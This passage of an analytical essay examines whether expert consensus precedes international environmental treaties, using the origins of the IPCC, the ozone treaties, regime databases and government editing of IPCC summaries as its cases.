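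We can infer less from the dates about what form the panel took. The June 1987 resolution asked for an assessment of how large climate change would be, when it would come and what effects it might have, but didn't mention what governments could do about it. WMO and UNEP added that subject in the summer of 1988, around the time of the Toronto conference. Agrawala credits the broad scope mainly to a WMO official, N. Sundararaman, who had worked on a similarly wide American assessment in the 1970s, and to a draft UN resolution from Malta. The Toronto conference may have contributed too.

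Agrawala's dates also pose a problem for Boehmer-Christiansen's claim that the IPCC replaced an independent group of advisers after the group gave awkward advice, because the workshops proposed their limits after the Executive Council had voted. Officials may still have acted on what they expected the advisers to do. According to *International Cooperation* (2026), part of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) history of climate science, conservatives in the Reagan administration feared the environmentalist pronouncements that the group was likely to stimulate. This fits the dates, but confirming it would take documents from 1986 or early 1987.

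The 1985 Villach conference helped cause the IPCC. Scientists there suggested a convention, Tolba took up the idea, and his letter forced the American government to decide on a reply. But most of the agencies that wrote the reply did not want a convention.

### A bargain in Washington

The United States had more influence over the reply than any other country. It emitted the most greenhouse gases, it paid the most to the UN, and its scientists had the most experience in assessing climate change. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (Hecht and Tirpak) describes how a board of federal agencies debated what to say to Tolba. Most agencies opposed negotiating a convention. Senior officials thought the evidence was too incomplete and contradictory to justify policies likely to be expensive. The Department of Energy complained that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials".

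The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department supported a convention, and suggested that governments might first prepare their own scientific assessment. The board settled on this because it suited everyone. The Department of Energy would get an assessment by official experts, and agencies that wanted to "buy time" would get several years. The EPA and the State Department had seen scientific assessments help governments agree on ozone, and hoped this one would also lead to agreement.

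Agrawala suspects that the Department of Energy had another motive for objecting. In the early 1980s it had been running its own climate assessment, which competed with the Villach workshops for some scientists, and its officials had tried to promote the assessment at Villach with little success. If Agrawala is right, the objection was partly about which experts would have influence.

American officials also wanted to limit Tolba's influence. They thought he had alienated friendly governments in Latin America during the ozone negotiations, and they didn't want him to control the climate issue in the same way, so they proposed that UNEP share the new panel with WMO. ICSU dropped out, partly because it was more interested in research than policy.

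One early proposal for the IPCC came from Alan Hecht, Bo Döös (a Swedish meteorologist) and others at the National Climate Program Office, the US federal office that coordinated climate work. Döös borrowed the design from an intergovernmental panel for a 1970s weather experiment. The US representative at WMO resisted the idea, so the United States never formally submitted its final proposal. WMO instead sent governments a slightly altered version.

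The evidence for this bargain comes from few witnesses. Agrawala relies on Hecht and Tirpak for much of what the agencies argued, so the two accounts aren't independent. Hecht helped draft a proposal, and both men were working for the EPA when they published their history, so they had some reason to present their agency as the far-sighted one. Agrawala, who interviewed several other participants, still found much of the process "shrouded in mystery".

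AIP goes further and describes the rule that every government must agree to a report's wording as "intended to be" a recipe for paralysis. Some officials may well have intended that, but it is doubtful that the American government as a whole did, since two of the agencies behind the proposal wanted a treaty.

### Why no treaty followed Villach

Agrawala asks what governments could have done instead of creating the IPCC, starting with the immediate negotiations Tolba wanted. He judges that climate science in 1985 was at least as strong as ozone science was when governments signed the ozone convention that year, and probably much stronger than acid rain science was when they signed a treaty on it in 1979. Neither treaty set limits at first, so governments could have signed a "bare-bones" climate convention on the same terms.

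He gives political reasons why they didn't. Cutting emissions might eventually mean rebuilding the energy industries on which most economies depend. Rich and poor countries would both have to take part, but the Villach scientists came mostly from rich ones and represented no government. A coalition of influential governments had also backed the acid rain and ozone treaties before negotiations began, and no such coalition existed for climate.

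The comparison with acid rain is less secure than Agrawala suggests. By 1979 Norway could point to measured sulphur and dead fish, even if others disputed the link between them. The damage from climate change was mostly a forecast, and the Villach conference said that nobody could rigorously attribute the warming so far to greenhouse gases alone. Perhaps climate scientists agreed with one another more than acid rain scientists did but had less visible damage to show ministers. If visible harm moves governments, the lack of a climate treaty had a scientific cause as well as a political one. In Agrawala's favour, governments signed the ozone convention before the discovery of the hole over Antarctica, so they didn't need dramatic proof in that case.

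It is also unclear how many experts outside the meeting shared the Villach view. In several surveys of climate experts from the early 1990s, summarised by AIP, a majority thought significant warming was likely, but when asked to rate their certainty from one to ten, most picked a number near the middle. About one in ten were fairly confident there would be no warming. Roughly two-thirds thought there was enough evidence to start taking policy steps. Agreement was probably no stronger in 1985. That is well short of Vickers's 95 per cent, though governments had signed the acid rain treaty with less agreement.

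Agrawala's point about the missing coalition risks being circular, because getting a treaty mostly requires governments that want one. To avoid this, he needs evidence of what governments wanted beyond the fact that they signed nothing. He has it for the United States, where most agencies opposed negotiations, but he says much less about what Britain, West Germany or India would have accepted in 1986.

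The IPCC's 1990 report kept the Villach range for warming, but by then many governments, especially in Western Europe, wanted a treaty. The politics had changed without a change in the estimate, which supports Agrawala. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1990 scientists also had better models and the public had lived through several unusually warm years.

In *The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem*, Allan draws a general lesson from Agrawala's argument. Science can put an issue on the agenda, but reducing uncertainty won't resolve it if governments can't see what a negotiated solution would look like. Science may still limit how early governments can act. Agrawala thinks the evidence in 1979 was enough to interest governments but not to cause serious concern, so an intergovernmental panel wasn't realistic until just after Villach.

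If he is right that no treaty was possible in 1986, the officials who wanted to buy time gained very little by creating the IPCC. But their own opposition was one of the main reasons no treaty was possible.

### Whether governments took back control

Peter Haas, whose theory predicts that experts will lead uncertain governments, sees the IPCC as a step backwards. Hughes reports in *Governments* that Haas thinks governments created the panel to gain control over the scientists and the diplomacy, because the issue had risen too quickly under the influence of an epistemic community. According to Allan, the lawyer Daniel Bodansky similarly wrote that the panel let governments "reassert governmental control" over a process driven by UNEP and activist scientists. Governments had no say in who attended Villach or what its report concluded, but in the IPCC they nominate authors, review drafts and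 approve the summaries.

Matthew Paterson, a political scientist who also used Haas's theory, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He saw in the IPCC "the epistemic community at its most organised". On his reading, the experts had succeeded, since governments had given them a permanent body and an official audience.

The American bargain partly supports Haas, because the Department of Energy objected to a report by people it had not appointed. Skodvin adds in *Origin and Design* that in 1988 governments had no other political body in which to discuss climate measures. They therefore discussed them in the IPCC's third working group, on responses, which the United States chaired. A study by Haas and David McCabe, cited by Skodvin, reported that American officials used the position to argue that their domestic efforts were working and that nothing more was urgent.

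But Hecht and Tirpak recall that the State Department and the EPA wanted the United States to chair the policy group, while the scientific agencies wanted to lead the science group. The State Department and the EPA were the two agencies most in favour of a convention. They may have wanted control in order to move faster, and then lost the argument inside their own government.

Governments elected Bolin to chair the whole panel, which is a bigger difficulty for Haas. Bolin had directed the assessment behind the Villach meeting and sat on the advisory group, so he was an odd choice if governments wanted to take the subject away from the scientists who had raised the alarm. Agrawala's explanation is that the American agencies, UNEP, WMO and the other governments all wanted different things, so none could control the panel and all could accept a respected independent scientist. Bolin's reputation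 then attracted other good scientists, which made the panel harder to pressure.

The timing also narrows Haas's claim, because the United States proposed an intergovernmental assessment before anyone at Bellagio or Toronto had called for limits. Governments could only have been reacting to Villach, to Tolba, or to what they feared would come next.

Comparing what the two bodies published suggests that governments regained more control over the advice than over the physical estimates. In its first report, the IPCC left the estimate of warming unchanged and said there was enough reason to begin with measures that governments could justify immediately, but it set no target like Toronto's. Agrawala thinks this control over the advice was partly justified, because he sees a tolerable rate of warming as a matter of values.

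### Whether the IPCC brought about the convention

Only 30 countries sent delegates to the first IPCC session. Over the next two years, about 170 scientists met in a dozen workshops to write the section on climate science, and nearly every climate expert in the world had a chance to comment on it. The scientists reported that the world was warming, but that the warming might still be natural. They expected the world to be about 1 degree warmer by 2025 and 3 degrees warmer before the end of the next century if emissions continued to grow.

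Soviet delegates disliked the result. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko had argued that warming would benefit agriculture and that cutting emissions "would be a crime against humanity". The final meeting, in Sweden in August 1990, nearly collapsed as governments prepared their positions for the negotiations to come.

That autumn, the report went to a world climate conference, which called for talks on a convention. The UN General Assembly then set up a negotiating committee, and governments signed the convention 18 months later. Hecht and Tirpak write that the IPCC's report "actually triggered" this process.

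The strongest testimony comes from Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations until 1993. He told Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental form had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. A ministry that sends someone to a panel has at least one person who must read the drafts and explain them to a minister. Ripert also said that Bolin's regular appearances before the negotiators kept up the pressure, and that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC.

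Agrawala considers Ripert a good witness because he wasn't a scientist with a stake in the panel and his country didn't have much at stake in climate policy. But Ripert wasn't an outsider, since he had chaired an IPCC committee on developing countries. Agrawala had also worked for the panel, as an analyst in the mid-1990s. Both men might be expected to think well of the IPCC, though that doesn't make the testimony false.

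Attendance gives some support to Ripert's claim about officials. The number of non-OECD countries at IPCC plenary sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990. This shows that more officials were exposed to the science, but not that it changed their minds, and governments that already cared about climate change were more likely to send someone. A better test would compare countries' positions in 1991 by how long their officials had attended, among countries that had shown equal interest beforehand.

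Ripert also thought the IPCC's working group on responses had saved the negotiators time by producing a first version of the convention's elements. But Hecht and Tirpak recall that delegates spent much of the first session on procedure and electing officers, although many rich countries had hoped it would produce a draft based largely on the working group's report. The working group's version may have been more useful later, but it did not save much time in February 1991.

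Many governments were already prepared to negotiate before the IPCC issued its first report. Bodansky lists other causes: a small group of environmentally minded scientists, public concern after the discovery of the ozone hole, and the North American heat and drought of 1988. Within about two months of the IPCC's first session, the General Assembly asked the panel to recommend elements for a possible convention. In November 1989, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, ministers and officials from more than 60 countries discussed freezing emissions by 2000, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan blocked the plan.

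The IPCC therefore can't have given governments the idea of a convention, but its report may have made the idea harder to reject. AIP quotes a historian of the negotiations who wrote that the scientific report had "seized the intellectual high ground", which weakened American arguments for delay because of uncertainty. The report did not persuade the officials with the most influence over American policy. Hecht and Tirpak name three senior advisers to President George H. W. Bush who were still not convinced that the evidence justified the cost of acting.

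Those advisers had some success in limiting what the convention required. European governments wanted a binding commitment to stabilise emissions by a fixed date, and the United States refused. Both sides had the same IPCC report and disagreed largely about the cost of acting. In 1990 the president's economic advisers estimated that switching to cleaner energy would cost the country between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. The following year Congress's technology office reported that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30 per cent within 25 years at little cost. Few European governments had modelled the effect on the whole economy, and their simpler calculations showed savings from efficient technology.

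Politics also strongly influenced the date of signature. The General Assembly had asked for a text in time for the Rio summit, and Bush would not promise to attend until he had seen one he could accept. In April 1992 British negotiators went to Washington and drafted a paragraph on emissions vague enough for both sides to accept. The other governments agreed to it, some reluctantly, to get Bush to Rio.

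Ripert's "definitely not" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. By late 1989, enough governments wanted a convention that a weak one would probably have followed without the IPCC. It might have come later than 1992 and with fewer developing countries, and the United States would have found it easier to stay out by saying the science was unsettled. Allan is closer to Ripert, and thinks there would probably not have been enough support without the academy reports, Villach and the IPCC. But he is counting all the scientific assessments together, and several of them predate the panel.

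## Whether treaties depend on prior agreement: ozone and wider comparisons

People who believe that governments act once scientists agree usually cite the treaties on the ozone layer. Ozone gas high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and if the layer thins, more people get skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. They based this argument on known chemistry and other researchers' data, and made no new measurements.

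It would be hard to claim that a government ordered this result to support a treaty. James Lovelock, who found CFCs in the atmosphere with equipment he had designed, worked outside the large research institutions and assumed the gases were harmless, as Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. It is less clear whether scientists had reached a consensus before governments signed anything.

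### What experts had agreed at each signature

| Agreement | What governments promised | What most experts accepted | What was still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Research, monitoring and exchange of information, with no limits | Chlorine from CFCs can destroy ozone | How much ozone the world would lose |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1999 | Growing emissions would thin the layer over the coming decades, and a hole was opening over Antarctica each spring | What caused the hole, and whether ozone was already thinning elsewhere |
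| London changes to the protocol, June 1990 | Industrialised countries would stop using CFCs by 2000 and pay into a fund for poorer ones | Chlorine from CFCs was the main cause of the hole, and ozone had also thinned over northern countries | How fast the losses would continue, and how soon industry could replace every use |

Three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention. Some retellings reverse the order. In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, the political scientist Roger Pielke criticises a chapter in a 2025 reference manual for American judges that places the discovery eight years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 article, in 1982. If that date were correct, the convention could have been a response to the hole.

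Pielke also points out that official estimates of the danger were falling as governments negotiated. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected that CFCs would destroy 11 to 16 per cent of the ozone over about a century. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1983. The chemistry was difficult, and Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light in the stratosphere, of which most models included about 150 or fewer.

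Pielke concludes that governments acted well before there was a consensus. There was indeed no consensus on the size of the ozone loss, but all three estimates were losses, so the committees were revising how bad the problem was, not whether it existed. The Vienna Convention also required little more than agreement that the question deserved study. The 1978 American ban on CFCs in most spray cans supports Pielke better, because it cost manufacturers money before anyone had observed any thinning.

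Negotiators failed to add limits on CFCs to the Vienna Convention, mainly because each side wanted the other to bear the cost. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to restrict CFCs in spray cans, as they had mostly done already. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had. A more precise estimate of ozone loss wouldn't have settled this disagreement.

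The Montreal Protocol is harder to explain by prior agreement, because it set limits. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, stresses that scientists had no commonly accepted explanation of the ozone hole when governments signed. American regulators left the hole out of their calculations, and when the EPA proposed a rule to carry out the protocol, it wrote that it had "de facto assumed that the ozone hole is not related to CFCs". In the month of the signing, researchers were still flying aircraft into the hole to find its cause. The next month, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely to blame.

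But governments did have an agreed account of the long-term risk. In the early 1980s Robert Watson, who went on to lead the international ozone assessments, noticed that there were six reports on ozone, by or for the European Community, the British government, two American bodies and two UN agencies. Industry and others focused on the differences. Watson persuaded researchers to write a single international assessment, which came out in 1986. The following year UNEP brought modellers together to compare their predictions for different limits on CFCs.

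Officials and government scientists therefore organised the scientific agreement that negotiators used in Montreal. They don't seem to have exaggerated the danger, because the models behind the assessment had not predicted the ozone hole.

The 1990 changes best fit the usual account. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review led by NASA, reported that ozone had thinned over the populated northern latitudes and that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. In September the head of the EPA called for a total ban on CFCs. The European Community's members agreed on a ban in March 1989, and governments made the phase-out binding in London in 1990.

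### How the United States and DuPont came to accept limits

Haas interviewed more than thirty-five people about the ozone negotiations. He concluded that an epistemic community gathered the information, took it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced when the limits came and how strict they were. He thought its most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once DuPont had accepted limits, other governments and firms had to decide what to do.

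Haas counts "concerned policymakers" as members of the epistemic community alongside atmospheric scientists. This is a difficulty because the community's influence on official policy is less surprising if its members include officials who already wanted regulation. Grundmann doubts that an epistemic community existed before Watson's assessments. He describes a few scientists, chiefly Rowland, who publicly called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, while many colleagues considered Rowland an extremist.

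Luck also played a part in Europe. The past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers first worked out the Community's position as a group, and the chair changed every six months. Haas notes that this group could support stricter limits when Britain was not in it, though Britain could still block them in the full committee.

Grundmann gives most of the credit to public concern. American diplomats, scientists and environmental groups campaigned abroad, and in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain American environmentalists active in Britain. In the weeks before the Montreal meeting, the *New York Times* ran eight articles on the subject and the German press only two, which Grundmann takes as a sign that strong policy goes with high public expectations. But a May 1987 article in *Nature*, cited by Haas, reported that West Germany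 was striving to eliminate CFCs by 2000, so its policy seems to have become ambitious without much press coverage.

Grundmann applies the same argument to climate change. He suggests, as a speculative lesson, that the IPCC harmed the case for emission cuts because scientists who wanted to preserve the consensus stopped campaigning and left the American media to sceptics. The comparison with ozone is also uneven, because DuPont dominated its market and its change of mind started a chain reaction, while no energy company has a similar position.

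Karen Litfin's book on the negotiations, *Ozone Discourses*, gives the main role to "knowledge brokers", who stand between researchers and decision-makers and choose how to present the findings. As India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995) summarises Litfin's account, experts persuade by getting their description of a problem accepted over rival ones, and their institutional position isn't decisive. In Haas's theory, by contrast, experts gain influence by taking official posts.

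A broker could choose between very different health projections. Models forecast ozone a hundred years ahead, so the results depended heavily on the assumed growth rate of CFC emissions. Haas reports that projected harm to public health was 90 per cent greater with growth of 2.5 per cent a year than with growth of 1.2 per cent, although the chemistry was the same. An official who wanted limits could show ministers the higher projection, and a manufacturer could show them the lower one, without either saying anything false.

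A simpler explanation is that DuPont had a substitute for CFCs to sell. According to Pielke, the company had about a quarter of the world CFC market, had identified a replacement for its main product by 1976 and had patented a way of making it by 1980. Its original CFC patents were due to expire. Grundmann objects that producers resisted regulation for almost twenty years, partly by claiming that there were no cost-effective alternatives. He adds that the alternatives reached the market only after the limits.

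These accounts are compatible, because few customers would buy a more expensive substitute while the original was legal. Litfin likewise argued that substitutes needed regulation and that regulation, at least in many people's minds, needed the promise of substitutes. A treaty suited DuPont better than an American law because it would also bind the company's foreign competitors.

But DuPont already had this interest in 1980 and didn't support international limits until 1986. In March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. An unchanged interest can't explain those dates by itself. Haas's theory can, because the company changed its position after the findings changed. The Montreal Protocol may also have contributed to the 1988 promise, since by then DuPont knew that much of its market would disappear.

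### Panels that the protocol's members created

The states that joined the Montreal Protocol set up three panels to advise them, one each on ozone science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The first reports came out in 1989, in time for the London meeting. The technology panel had separate committees for aerosols, foams, refrigeration, solvents, fire-fighting chemicals and the pesticide methyl bromide. Its members came from industry, universities, governments and campaign groups, and each committee had one chair from a developing country and one from a developed country.

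Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, call the method "start and strengthen". States accepted modest limits before the proof was conclusive, then tightened them and extended them to more chemicals as the panels reported. Canan and colleagues stress that the panels' advice went to governments unedited. In this respect the panels were more independent of their sponsors than the IPCC. Stephen Andersen helped run the technology panel, though, so he would be expected to think well of it.

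The ozone regime produced expert agreement on whether industry could do without CFCs, a different question from the 1974 hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone. By 1989 most experts already accepted that hypothesis. They didn't yet know whether a factory could clean circuit boards or make foam without CFCs, and companies had little reason to find out while the limits were only a possibility. Once the limits were law, companies ran trials and the panels collected the results. Governments therefore created the agreement by giving companies a reason to produce evidence. Some panel members worked for companies that stood to gain from particular answers, but a substitute that didn't work would have failed in the factory whatever the panel reported.

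The panels did not always prevail. Canan and colleagues report that agricultural interests, backed by the governments of Australia, Canada and the United States, delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide and threatened the protocol's scientific basis. Expert advice evidently had more influence when the affected industry had a substitute it was willing to use.

### Problems on which governments signed nothing

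Acid rain, ozone and climate change all led to treaties, so they can't show what happens when states fail to agree on one. Dimitrov (2006), in *Science and International Environmental Policy*, criticises research on cooperation for concentrating on successes and ignoring problems on which states have no agreement, which he calls nonregimes. His book compares two successes, the treaties on ozone and cross-border air pollution, with two failures, the long negotiations over a forest treaty and the absence of a treaty on coral reefs.

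Dimitrov asks what experts agreed about rather than whether they agreed. He separates knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences, particularly those that cross borders. He concludes that shared knowledge of cross-border consequences matters most for a treaty. Governments had plenty of information about how much forest the world was losing and why, but they agreed much less on what one country lost when another cut down its own forests.

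The reason is that a government has no motive to bargain until it knows how it would gain from other countries' restraint, as with Midland's minister in the invented blame matrix. Dimitrov's distinction also helps explain the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 scientists hadn't explained the ozone hole and weren't sure that ozone was thinning anywhere else. But they knew that any loss would let in more ultraviolet light, and that CFCs from one country spread around the world.

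Whether states agree on a treaty may depend on the consequences themselves rather than on what people know about them. If most of the damage from cutting forests stays at home, states have little to negotiate, however well informed they are. Timber interests and fears for national sovereignty may also have been enough to prevent a forest treaty. Four cases can't separate these explanations. A problem whose effects crossed borders before governments knew it would help. Sulphur, which causes acid rain, was already crossing Europe in the 1960s, when most officials thought of it as a local problem and did not consider a treaty. That supports Dimitrov, though it is only one more case.

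Knowledge of cross-border consequences is clearly not enough on its own, as the missing climate treaty after Villach shows.

### What makes a scientific assessment influential

The Global Environmental Assessment Project, a research programme based at Harvard, compared official reviews of science instead of treaties. Clark and colleagues write that the researchers at first expected an assessment's influence to depend mostly on the content of its report and on its authors' links with those who would use it, and were particularly interested in credibility. After a first round of case studies they concluded that an assessment needs three things:

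- Credibility, meaning that users believe the facts and methods are sound.
- Salience, meaning that users think the information is relevant to decisions they have to make.
- Legitimacy, meaning that users think the process was fair and took account of the concerns of the people affected.

Expert agreement mainly makes an assessment more credible. An assessment that nearly every specialist supports could still fail because it answered a question no minister was asking, or because poorer countries had no part in it. The researchers think an assessment must meet some minimum on all three conditions to have influence, and that even meeting it doesn't guarantee influence.

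The conditions depend on what an audience thinks of a report, so the same report can meet them in one place and not in another. In one of the case studies, Frank Biermann examined why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in richer countries. Anthony Patt compared farmers in Zimbabwe who used rainfall forecasts in their planting decisions with farmers who ignored them.

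Organisers also have to make trade-offs, because measures that improve one condition often damage another. If a panel replaces some of its leading specialists with scientists nominated by developing countries, those countries may trust the panel more, but others may trust its findings less. On this view, government involvement can do more than contaminate science, because it may also persuade governments to listen.

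Some of the project's own cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that assessments need all the affected regions to take part from the start in order to be legitimate and influential. Noelle Eckley Selin studied assessments of persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. The assessments concentrated on Europe and North America, yet they significantly influenced global negotiations.

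Clark and colleagues say they meant to explore propositions, not test hypotheses. They chose cases for variety, and the case-study authors went back to look for the three conditions after the first round had suggested them. Because the conditions came from these cases, the same cases can't confirm them.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A government that has already decided to act will probably find a supporting report relevant and its authors fair, so salience and legitimacy could follow from the policy. Checking this would require asking officials what they thought of an assessment before their governments took a position. Such evidence would also help with the ozone case, where it is hard to tell whether Watson's assessment persuaded officials or gave those who already wanted limits something to cite.

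### Counting across regimes

Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn built a database to study more than single cases. According to the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database*, 46 experts rated 23 environmental regimes from their formation to 1998, using a codebook of 136 questions. The team divided each regime into elements by legal part and, where something important had changed, by period. Ozone accounts for seven of these elements, including the Montreal Protocol before and after 1990.

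*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) counts 92 elements. Two experts independently rated 80 of them and one expert rated the other 12, giving 172 sets of ratings. The study compares the results with a smaller database from the Oslo-Seattle Project, which covers 14 regimes and has 37 usable cases.

Both databases include ratings for improved knowledge. On a scale from 0 (every case rated lowest) to 1 (every case rated highest), the average was 0.78 in the larger database and 0.82 in the smaller one. The averages for the state of the problem itself were 0.63 and 0.46, though the smaller project used a stricter standard. In the experts' judgement, regimes did better at improving knowledge than at solving problems.

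That fits the view that regimes help to produce agreement, and it is not surprising. In *Institutions, knowledge, and change* (2006), Breitmeier points out that states write research, monitoring and data exchange into many framework conventions, including the one on acid rain. But better knowledge need not bring consensus, because more research can also give each side its own evidence.

Breitmeier and colleagues then tested whether knowledge was associated with success, holding one other factor constant at a time. In the smaller database, regimes that improved knowledge more also changed behaviour more, with an average correlation of 0.59 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). In the larger database the correlations were weaker, at 0.28 for compliance with the rules and 0.22 for improvement in the problem.

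They also searched for combinations of conditions that led to success. A good understanding of the problem was part of every successful combination in the larger database and all but one in the smaller, but it was never sufficient by itself. The worst situation was a poorly understood problem on which states had sharply opposed interests. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when a capable organisation faced a well-understood problem with little conflict, and one to eight when a weak organisation faced a poorly understood problem with a lot of conflict.

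These figures do not prove causation. States that are serious about a problem may both fund more research and obey the rules, in which case neither causes the other. The same expert often rated both a regime's science and its success, and an expert who admired the regime might have rated both generously. The 172 sets of ratings also come from only 23 regimes, so they contain much less independent information than 172 separate cases would. When Breitmeier and colleagues tried to predict changes within regimes over time, their model predicted improvements fairly well but missed every decline.

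The database includes only regimes that exist, which is its biggest limitation for deciding whether consensus or the regime comes first. It can show that regimes with better knowledge tend to work better, but not that governments needed that knowledge to sign. Testing that would require adding problems on which governments negotiated but signed nothing, such as forests, and recording how far experts agreed on each problem before the talks began.

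## Whether government sponsorship changes what experts conclude

Governments destroy evidence most directly when they change what experts conclude. The IPCC is a good case for studying this because government delegates approve its most widely read text line by line. The panel also publishes its review drafts after each report, so outsiders can see what changed.

### How an IPCC report is made

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Its volunteer scientists work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways of cutting emissions. Each group writes a volume of more than 1,000 pages and condenses it into a Summary for Policymakers of about 30. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), governments can act at almost every step.

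| Step | What scientists do | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Invited experts draft an outline | Nominate some of the experts, then agree on the outline, schedule and budget |
| Choosing authors | The Bureau, the panel's elected leadership, selects the authors | Elect the Bureau and nominate authors |
| Drafting | Authors write the chapters and must describe rival views that have significant support | Have no formal role |
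| Review | Experts comment on two drafts and the authors revise them | Comment on the second draft, and again on the summary |
| Approving the summary | Authors advise whether proposed wording fits the chapters | Debate the text and agree on every line |
| Accepting the chapters | Lead authors remain responsible for the content | Accept each volume as a whole |

Governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line. They accept the chapters as balanced without discussing individual sentences, and the volume must be labelled "not approved in detail" on its cover. In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) argues that the authors' presence keeps any changes to the summary consistent with the chapters.

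After the approval session, authors may still edit the chapters to make them consistent with the summary. This raises the concern that delegates could rewrite the summary and then have the chapters altered to match. Frederick Seitz's accusation about the 1995 report concerned late changes to a chapter. But the summary must itself agree with the chapters, and the lead authors must list their later changes in writing.

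Governments have more freedom to shape a report before anyone starts writing. In *The Politics of Approval* (2024), Hughes describes how many rich countries wanted the 2014 IPCC report to assess the official division of countries into developed and developing, while large emitters outside the developed group resisted any chapter heading that would allow it. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments adopted 1.5°C as an aspiration for limiting warming and invited the IPCC to report on it, although scientists had previously shown little interest in that figure. The resulting 2018 report was inconvenient for governments even though they had chosen its question, because it found that emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 to meet that goal.

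### Who does the talking

The IPCC has 195 member countries, but only about half regularly send anyone to its plenary meetings. At the October 2010 plenary in Busan, South Korea, where the room was less than half full, Hughes counted every intervention from the floor. The ten countries that spoke most often made 64 per cent of the interventions. The ten that spoke longest, a nearly identical list, took 69 per cent of the speaking time. The United States spoke 50 times, Switzerland 43 and Saudi Arabia 33. Seven of the ten most frequent speakers had a national on the Bureau.

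Hughes's count covers one meeting on general business, not an approval session, and a country can talk a lot without getting its way. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, found that no single delegation dominated the March 2023 session on the latest synthesis report. That is compatible with Hughes's count, since ten countries can dominate together even if none does alone. The session ran 49 hours late, which raised concerns about who was still there to agree to the final text.

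Governments also differ in how much they prepare. In a survey that Hughes cites, 32 per cent of the developing and former communist countries that replied had not organised a national review of any of the IPCC products in question, compared with 12.5 per cent of developed countries. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the scientists who drafted the summaries in the last two cycles. Any distortion is therefore likely to favour governments with the staff to prepare, but these include the United States, Saudi Arabia and Germany, which want different things from a climate report.

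### What delegates have changed

QUNO, the Quaker office at the United Nations, attends as an observer and described how the 2023 session worked. Governments debated a sentence, observers could then speak, and the authors then proposed changing or keeping the wording. The authors can refuse a sentence that the chapters don't support, but they can't make governments keep one that the chapters do support, because every line needs agreement. Delegates can therefore remove a true statement much more easily than they can insert a false one.

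The early disputes mostly concerned tone. In 1990 the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted more caveats. In 1995 the scientists' draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for a weaker word, and the final wording was "discernible".

The best-documented deletion came in April 2014, when the working group on cutting emissions met in Berlin and removed charts from its draft summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and any grouping had implications for who should cut emissions. The written comments that Hughes collected show both sides preparing. One comment, in line with the developed countries' position, objected to a sentence saying that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change,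 arguing that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of emissions since 1850. A comment from the other side asked the authors to delete a phrase saying that emissions from developing countries had "grown rapidly". China wanted historical emissions per person included.

Each side had figures that supported its position. Delegates could not agree on the groupings, so they removed the income-group charts from the summary, though the charts stayed in the volume's longer Technical Summary and in the chapters. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had also cut about three-quarters of the text on that subject.

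No one falsified a number in Berlin, and the charts were available in the full volume, but authors told Hughes that only reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter. Officials who relied on the summary were in a similar position to the policy makers in Weatherall's simulation, who heard only the results that someone had chosen to pass on, except that in Berlin governments were making that choice for themselves.

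The latest completed cycle, which ended in 2023, had similar fights. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, reports long arguments in February 2022 between rich countries, poor countries and authors over the phrase "losses and damages" in the summary on impacts. The phrase closely resembles "loss and damage", the heading under which poor countries seek money for climate harm. The summary kept the phrase, in the plural and with its own definition.

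For the 2023 synthesis, EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concludes that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia succeeded in weakening the message. It relies on the account in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, the only media outlet that organisers let into the negotiations. That account is decent evidence of what delegates asked for, but showing that the final text misrepresents the science would require comparing each sentence with the chapter behind it.

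### Which way the pressure runs

If one determined government can block a sentence, the text is likely to end up close to what the most reluctant government will accept. The summaries would then be too mild, the opposite of what critics such as Bate and Seitz feared.

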